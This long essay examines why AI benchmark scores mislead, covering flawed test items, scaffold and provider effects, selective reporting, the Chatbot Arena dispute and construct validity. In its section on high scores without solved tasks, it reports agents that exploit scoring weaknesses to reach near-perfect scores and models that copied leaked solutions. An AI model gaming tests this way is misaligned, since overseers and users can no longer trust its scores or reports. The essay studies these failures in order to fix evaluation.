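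The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit items that a model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason a model fails. About 82 audited items had flaws, so the share for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 16% (82/500), if none of the 362 unaudited items is flawed, to 89% (444/500), if all of them are.

Knowing how OpenAI chose the items helps narrow this range. If a model consistently passes an item, the item's tests must accept at least one solution. We can therefore reasonably assume that overly strict tests are no more common among the unaudited items than among the audited ones, which lowers the upper limit for this flaw to about 59%. The true share is probably much closer to 16%, though a model might pass a flawed item by remembering the original fix.

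The same argument doesn't work for tests that are too lenient, because an audit of failures would miss most of them. Models will usually pass an item whose tests accept wrong solutions, so most such items would be among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

Brand and Denain had made a much lower estimate in 2025, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 items that none of the five best agents could solve and judged 14 invalid. They then applied this rate to the rest of the unsolved items and to items that only one or two agents had solved. OpenAI's 82 items exceed that estimate even if every other item is sound. The two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards, but Brand and Denain say theirs were deliberately strict.

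The audit makes an 80% score hard to interpret. A model with that score passed 400 of the 500 items. If it failed all 82 flawed items, it passed 400 of the other 418, or 96%. If it passed all 82 by remembering the fixes, it passed only 318 of the 418, or 76%. Two models with the same score could therefore differ by up to 20 points on the items that reviewers did not find flawed. This uncertainty is far larger than the score's margin of sampling error, and it supports OpenAI's decision to stop reporting the benchmark. Supporting the stronger claim that recent gains mostly reflect exposure in training would require item-level results for successive models, which OpenAI didn't publish.

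### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited those tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation.

This time an automated filter examined every task and flagged 286. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

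Both figures assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. If they were all broken, the engineers' share would be 95%. That is much less plausible here than for the older benchmark's unaudited items, because the filter checked every task and could flag both lenient and strict tests. But it may have missed some flaws, and reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks would show how many.

The company Datacurve did start from a random sample. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge the solutions. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. The sampling is better, but all 900 attempts concern the same 30 tasks, so these figures are much less precise than they would be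 if each attempt were at a different task. They also depend on the language model's judgments being right, and they come from a company with a rival benchmark.

The problem extends beyond programming. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent to examine 168 benchmarks and found serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. We would expect a rise if the removed tasks had often marked correct solutions as wrong. The changes in ranking matter more because they mean the flaws affected some models more than others.

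OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write from scratch and keep private. This reduces contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find flawed items. Ganhotra complains that developers already publish scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can check. He also complains that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of items.

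### Scaffolds, settings and providers

Even with sound items, a score depends on the whole set-up in which the model ran. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The differences used to be larger. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold.

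Scores also vary with the provider, the company whose servers run the model. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, a model that many providers offer, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the model scored about 80% with the best providers and less than 40% with the worst. Some providers refused requests when busy, and others cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised.

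Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. That is right if the score is meant to estimate what a customer of that provider would get. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should fix the errors first, as Epoch AI does for the scores it normally publishes. A reader who sees only "GLM-4.6: 40%" can't tell whether the score is for the provider's service or for the model itself.

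Some apparent effects of the set-up are just noise. When Epoch AI tried different instructions and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. The Decoder nevertheless presented the range as an effect of the set-up.

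Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a table of SWE-bench Verified scores published with Claude Opus 4.6, in which only two models had comparable results. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It retested the main models and now shows only the new results by default, because combining the old and new scores in one trend line would have made the upgrade look like progress in the models.

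These choices may not matter much on simpler tests. When Epoch AI ran GPQA independently, most of its scores were close to those the developers had reported. GPQA uses multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator has fewer decisions to make than when testing an agent that has to use tools in a software environment.

### High scores without solved tasks

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the test. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent from the University of California, Berkeley, that looked for weaknesses in how benchmarks award points. It scored 100% on six of the eight benchmarks and at least 73% on the other two, without solving a single task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated search for such weaknesses in ten benchmarks. The search found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on most of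 the benchmarks.

These agents were built to cheat, so the results don't measure how often ordinary models cheat, but some do. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench after reading the solutions in later versions of the code, which had been left in the test environment by mistake. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions in a similar way.

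If a capable agent and a cheating one would both score close to 100%, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, and a reader can't tell from the score which one produced it. She needs a record of what the agent did, or a test without the weakness. Many weaknesses can be repaired. On four of the ten benchmarks, the automated search also proposed repairs, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

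### Using one test set many times

A test set can lose its independence even if no model trains on it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit a model, see its score on hidden test data, change the model and submit again. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A team that keeps changes that raise its score will gradually fit its model to the particular test items, which is called adaptive overfitting.

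Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 100 sets of random answers. The team can report only the best score, which will be about 56% by luck. But it can do better by using all 100 scores. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote. The sets now average about 51.8%, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 64%. On new questions, the team would still score about 50%.

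In general, the error from picking the best of k unrelated models on n test examples grows with √((log k)/n), while the error from an adaptive strategy can grow with √(k/n). If developers behave like this team, a popular test set with thousands of submissions should become worthless.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested many existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

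The pattern across models suggested that the drop had a cause other than adaptive overfitting. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer models' gains should have shrunk or vanished on new ones. Instead, models that did better on the old images had an even larger lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that the models did not generalize well to them. The old and new items therefore did not come from one distribution, even though the team had tried to copy the original process.

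This is good evidence that heavy reuse of test sets did little harm in image classification. One possible reason is that competing models tend to fail on the same images, so testing a thousand of them reveals much less about the hidden answers than testing a thousand unrelated guesses would. Reuse could still do harm elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 items.

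### When rankings hold and scores don't

The ImageNet result suggests that benchmark scores can misstate how well models perform but still rank them correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, defends benchmarks on this basis. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have restricted access to their test sets, but they put them online for everyone to use, and the field still made progress.

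According to Hardt, model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but scores do not. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 usually did better on ImageNet too. Researchers also built the ImageNot dataset from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

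A researcher choosing which design to develop further could rely on the benchmark ranking without believing the accuracy figures. But a company deciding whether a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, which a ranking doesn't show. Rankings can also reverse when systems have different strengths, as with the model that did well on short tasks and the one that did better on long ones. And when two models are only two or three points apart, sampling error alone can put them in the wrong order.

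Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models. In that era, researchers trained all the models on the same data, whereas developers of language models each use their own, mostly undisclosed data. One model may therefore rank above a better one because its training included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before the test. This works if evaluators can train the models, which they often can't do with proprietary ones.

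Language models can also do many kinds of task, so benchmarks often combine results from several tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which the tasks are the voters. The order of the leading models can then depend on which weaker models are included. For example, if model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A leads. If two weaker models are added that come last on those two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem but makes the result depend on how each task is scored.

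Hardt's last concern is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Evaluators can use other models as judges, but these judges tend to rate their own answers too highly. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a small number of reliable human verdicts. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

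## Scores chosen before they are published

Even when the items, the set-up and the grader are all sound, a published score will tend to be too high if someone compared several scores and published the best. Suppose a developer tests equally good variants of a model, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. With two variants, the scores will differ by chance by 1.13 standard errors on average, so the higher one will average about 0.56 standard errors above the true value. With ten, the best score will be too low only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard errors too high with ten variants, about 2.0 with 27, and about 2.25 with 50.

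On a fixed benchmark, the variants' errors are not independent, because all the variants attempt the same items. Items that happen to suit the whole family raise every variant's score, so this shared luck doesn't affect which variant the developer selects. If the variants' scores have correlation r, the inflation from selection is multiplied by √(1 − r). For 27 variants that would each pass 80% of items like those in a 500-item test, the best score is about 3.6 points too high if the errors are independent and 2.5 points too high if r is 0.5.

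Any estimate of how much selection inflates a score must use the correlation between versions on the score used for ranking. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined five versions of one small model on two benchmarks. The correlation between versions was about 0.90 when all items were pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, because the smaller benchmark, with 9% of the items, contributed 91% of the noise in that average. Using 0.90 for a ranking based on the average would understate the inflation by more than half.

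The top score on a public ranking is also a selected score, even if nobody hid any results, because the leader is ahead partly through luck. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate its size in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of items from a benchmark, ranking all the models again, and measuring how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale this excess down to match the full number of items. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries, the correction lowers the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

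### From votes to ratings

The best-documented dispute about selected scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and sets the chance that model i beats model j at:

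P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site finds the strengths that best fit the votes and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11.0 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The table shows how much the best of several equally good variants would gain by luck.

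| Variants tested | Inflation in standard errors | Rating points after 1,000 votes each | Rating points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.7 | 14.3 |

If the variants differ in quality, the developer gains more from testing many of them, but a smaller share of the gain is luck. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 3,000 votes. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the highest-rated of 27 variants is about 42 points above the family's average. The true differences account for 400/440, or 91%, of the variance, so about 38 of the 42 points are real and about 4 are error.

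### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The critics were mostly researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, past copies of the leaderboard, and the requests the site had sent to Cohere's models. None of these sources showed private tests. To find them, the team collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

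The researchers used this method to count 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. The site's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. Developers could choose which variant to release and leave the other scores unpublished. The count relies on the models' answers, in a few cases on a single answer, and the researchers could not trace 14 more variants to a company. They also couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained.

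The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered publicly differed from the one people could download. The leaderboard's operators said it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version. The customised version's rating could not show how the downloadable one would do, however many votes it received.

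To test the effect of selection directly, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The published margins were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Ordinary chance variation can still move a model several places. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference.

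In the paper's main simulation, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above a single submission. That requires the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting noise alone would produce after 3,000 votes. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B are consistent with that spread, but one pair is weak evidence.

Singh and colleagues also argue that the companies had unequal access to data. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers collected. Past requests help a developer prepare for future ones, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

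To estimate how much such data help, the team trained three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the site. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, so the gain was specific to requests and judgments of this kind.

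Removing models can distort the ratings too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the requests people made while it was active. But requests changed over time, with the share in English falling from over 80% in April 2023 to just over half by January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

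### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this, though not the count of 27. The operators say their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. They put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the critics' 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from definitions, because the critics' two categories of open model add up to 38.6%. The operators also object that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on the site's data.

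The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing inflates scores. The original paper put the gain at about 100 points, while the operators' simulation found about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In their note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the critics had not separated luck from real differences between variants, and add that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues now give 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the paper still has 100 points for ten. An appendix treats identical and different variants separately, and gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. That figure uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants, and the exact calculation gives 14.3 points.

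The operators are right that selection raises a rating only modestly above its true value. Messing independently estimates that it could add about 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the leaderboard. Replacing the voters with a single AI judge would raise this to 41 points, because more votes don't reduce the error from the choice of judge and instructions.

But the operators' answer leaves open whether the ranking is fair. A company that picks the best of 27 different variants gets a real advantage in winning votes on this site over one that enters a single model. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a family of models that is weaker on average overtakes a stronger family this way. Apart from the small inflation, a visitor can still rely on the ranking to choose between the two published models, but not to judge which company makes better models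 in general.

### Which rules have changed

The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September goes further in one respect, because it covers every model tested anonymously before release, but it specifies only "enough" fresh votes, not a number. The site also committed in the policy to recording every retired model in a public list, as the critics had asked.

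Arena's rules (2026), dated April 30, keep both arrangements. Public models now typically have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with exceptions for new and leading models. Previously, a model's chance rose with its score. The site also gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this widened the margins of error and produced more ties.

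The operators have not adopted the critics' two main proposals, which were to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. Developers may still test several variants privately, are the only ones who receive the results, and can withdraw a variant before its rating has stabilised. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

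### Choosing benchmarks, settings and rivals

A developer who tests only one model can still select results by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good on 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each has a standard error of 2 points. Chance alone will put the new model ahead on about ten of them, by an average of 1.6 points. If the developer reports only those ten, the new model will beat its rival on every benchmark readers see.

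Varying the settings gives a developer more scores to choose from. Five wordings of the instructions and two scaffolds produce ten scores on every benchmark, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that changes in formatting alone can change how models rank. A developer could also report a different model variant for each benchmark, so that the table of results doesn't describe any single model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that this happened with Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit".

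Developers also decide which rivals to include and usually run those rivals themselves, which lets them make the comparison too easy. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods performed. The same paper describes others that reported gains from a training method largely because their scores for the models before training were lower than those other people had obtained.

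It is harder to measure how much developers' choices distort the overall picture of AI progress. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's 2023 report and 65.22% in an outside test. A single gap like this could come from an honest difference in set-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for a general pattern by comparing models' estimated capabilities on nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and ten that they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported scores strategically. This result counts against a very large effect, but a test with so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate one.

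### Reading the blanks

An unreported score is missing data, and if the developer left it out because it was low, it is missing not at random. Suppose a release reports 12 of 20 well-known benchmarks and the model leads its rival on all 12. Without assumptions about the other eight, we can infer only that the model leads on between 60% and 100% of the 20. If the developer reports every lead and nothing else, the share is exactly 60%. If the developer left out the eight because they were too expensive to run, the share may be close to 100%.

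To do this calculation, readers need a list of benchmarks that the developer didn't choose. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) listed 19 benchmarks and checked four models' official documents for them. It separately marked scores that belonged to an experimental version rather than the released product. An audit that takes its benchmarks from developers' own reports misses the ones developers avoided. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* drew part of its list this way, from benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five release reports, which suits its purpose of checking influential tests for faults.

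Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tested without publishing their scores. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, choosing among 27 related variants requires the same correction as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones. They applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. Sampling error alone could explain 391 of these leads, so they were not significant even without hidden variants. One of the other three stopped being significant if the developer had tested as few as three variants.

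### What each remedy restores

An evaluator can register a test in advance by publishing the benchmarks, settings, rival systems and number of runs before seeing any results. Readers then know which scores to expect and can notice if one is missing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals also ask how many configurations a researcher tried. But AI tests are quick to run, so a developer can run one privately, look at the score, and then register the test. Registration is therefore most convincing when the developer has had no access to the test items, or when an outside evaluator runs the test.

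Developers can also register in advance what they will conclude from a result. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer may prefer a low score and selection would favour low scores instead of high ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the standard and found that some of the recommended information was missing from all of them.

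If a leaderboard's operators publish every submission, readers learn how many variants there were and how much their ratings differ. Suppose 27 variants have 3,000 votes each and their ratings have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Voting noise alone would produce that much variation, so the best estimate of the winner's true rating is the average of all 27. If the standard deviation is 21 points, readers can expect about 91% of the winner's lead over that average to be real. The publication rule has to cover everything a company submits because, as Messing points out, developers can enter models under different names.

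Scoring the winner on new data removes the luck from its selection, even if nobody knows how many variants there were. The developer picks the winner with one set of votes or items, and the evaluator scores it with another. Xu and colleagues used this method to check their correction. They chose the leader on half of a benchmark's items and scored it on the other half. The leader's score on the first half differed from its score on the second half by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

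The new score must exclude the old votes, however. If the best of 27 equally good variants is 12.7 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes still leaves it about 7.6 points too high. Using only the fresh votes removes the inflation. Arena's published rules don't specify whether votes from before the release still count once a score is no longer preliminary. Fresh votes also can't correct for a developer's choice of benchmarks, or for a variant tuned to please voters.

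In an independent evaluation, every model is tested under the same settings, and the seller doesn't choose which rivals its model is compared with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that without independent evaluation, no change of method can remove the conflict of interest. But independence is not enough if the developer decides which results become public. Independent users cast the votes on Chatbot Arena, and developers could still choose which of their scores to publish. Independent rankings are also subject to the winner's curse, meaning that the top model's score tends to be too high because chance helped put it first.

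Item-level results let outsiders calculate the correlation between models and repeat the corrections that Xu and colleagues or Yang and Chen propose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces the OpenEval archive, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Such records can't reveal a run that the developer never released, so they work best for tests registered in advance.

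## From a score to a claim about ability

Suppose a developer registers a test in advance, publishes every run, and reports that its model correctly answered 90% of the questions in a legal benchmark. Even if every question is sound, a reader who concludes that the model is good at legal reasoning is inferring something the score doesn't directly measure. Legal reasoning is a construct, a general property that people infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about such a property.

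Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they had no direct way to check traits such as personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct is defined by a network of predictions. Scores on a reasoning test, for example, should agree with scores on other reasoning tests and predict success in jobs that require reasoning. Samuel Messick later treated validity as one overall judgment about what a score means and how people may use it. The evidence for that judgment includes the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Michael Kane recast the judgment as an argument that states each step from the score to the conclusion and supports each step separately.

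### One score, several rival claims

A riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why the score alone can't settle what a model is good at. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue" just as well. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. The two hypotheses make different predictions only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

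*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that benchmark results leave open a choice like the one between green and grue emeralds, except that the rival claims are believable. The model with the 90% score may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions that come with the relevant legal texts, or only at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. If all three claims predict the same answers on the benchmark, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. More questions of the same kind won't change that ratio, but a request that requires the model to find the current law itself could.

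Goodman's answer was that people should prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in many past predictions. "Legal reasoning" has a similar record when applied to people, since a student who does well in a law exam can usually look up a statute too. It has much less of a record for language models, and Kearns (2026) warns against assuming that they behave as our intuitions about people suggest (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

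### Stating a claim and cutting it back

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's approach for machine learning in four steps. The researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it follows, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Inferring from a high score that a model can reason mathematically requires that the model hasn't seen the problems before, that its success doesn't depend on their exact wording, and that skills such as reading and arithmetic don't explain the differences in scores. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report that the benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator, which reduces the role of arithmetic, but didn't separate reading from reasoning. They also report that models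 did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because of contamination. They therefore accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people extend the claim to logical reasoning.

The scoring rule can also fail to match the construct. In the ImageNet challenge, each picture has one official label, and a model gets full credit if any of its five guesses matches it. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model succeeds if it guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" but fails if it guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier", although all five of these are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. Partly for this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka narrow the claim to ImageNet's ranking of models.

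A low score alone doesn't show that something can't be done. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as the school grades of 15-year-olds, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for grades. To infer that such outcomes are unpredictable, one also has to show that the models were varied enough, that there were enough data, and that the surveys measured the factors that matter to those outcomes. Similarly, before inferring from failed attempts that an AI model can't do a task, an evaluator has to rule out that the model would have succeeded with a better scaffold.

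The psychologist Denny Borsboom instead treats validity as a property of the test itself. A test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in scores. On this view, whether GSM8K is a valid test of reasoning doesn't depend on what anyone concludes from it, whereas on Kane's view the same score can support one conclusion and not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as compatible, with Borsboom's defining validity and Kane's describing how to establish it. Kane's is easier to apply to a published score, because readers can assess a narrow claim without first agreeing on whether a model has a single property called reasoning. But Borsboom's question of what causes the scores is still important. If large models are better at almost everything, a reasoning score will predict success elsewhere even if it has little to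 do with reasoning.

### Two sound studies that do not join

Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds adds that people first have to check that the links form a chain, and states this as a non-composition principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for its intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that takes step C₁ and then step C₂. Even if the evidence for each step is good enough, the evidence for the combined inference may not be.

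Suppose, as Reynolds does, that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant texts, and that in another study lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an AI research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will nearly always be right, because neither study tests whether the tool finds the relevant cases. The benchmark supplies the texts, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts. If the tool fails to find the controlling case for 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos will be defective, even though both studies are correct.

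Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools retrieve documents from an authoritative database. In a preregistered study, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in each tool's answers to more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

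Combining the results of two studies can give a wrong prediction even if both cover the same systems, requests and defects. Suppose one study finds that system A, which has a high benchmark score, writes 10 defective drafts in 100, while system B, which has a low score, writes 40. The other finds that lawyers catch 45 of these 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that one defective memo will remain from A and four from B. But suppose all of B's defects are invented citations that any reviewer notices, while half of A's are omissions that reviewers can't detect from the page. The lawyers then catch all 40 of B's defects but only five of A's, so A leaves five defective memos and B leaves none, even though A has the better benchmark score.

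Reynolds recommends comparing the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. His main example, which uses invented numbers, is a fictional Ontario law firm that wants to use a research tool for two kinds of employment question. The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing what the tool wrote, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The firm will approve the tool for a kind of question only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective, and if no reviewed memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

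| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Rejected |

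If the firm had pooled the two kinds of request under ordinary conditions, it would have found 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, and might have rejected a use that was safe enough. The firm also can't tell from its results whether higher benchmark scores go with fewer defects, because it tested only one system, with one score. To find out, it would have to run several systems on the same requests. For its own decision, it can rely on the local study and ignore the benchmark.

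### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the creators of benchmarks support the claims they make for them. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read them and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, and 12.3% took all of them from easily available data. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what its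 creators say it measures.

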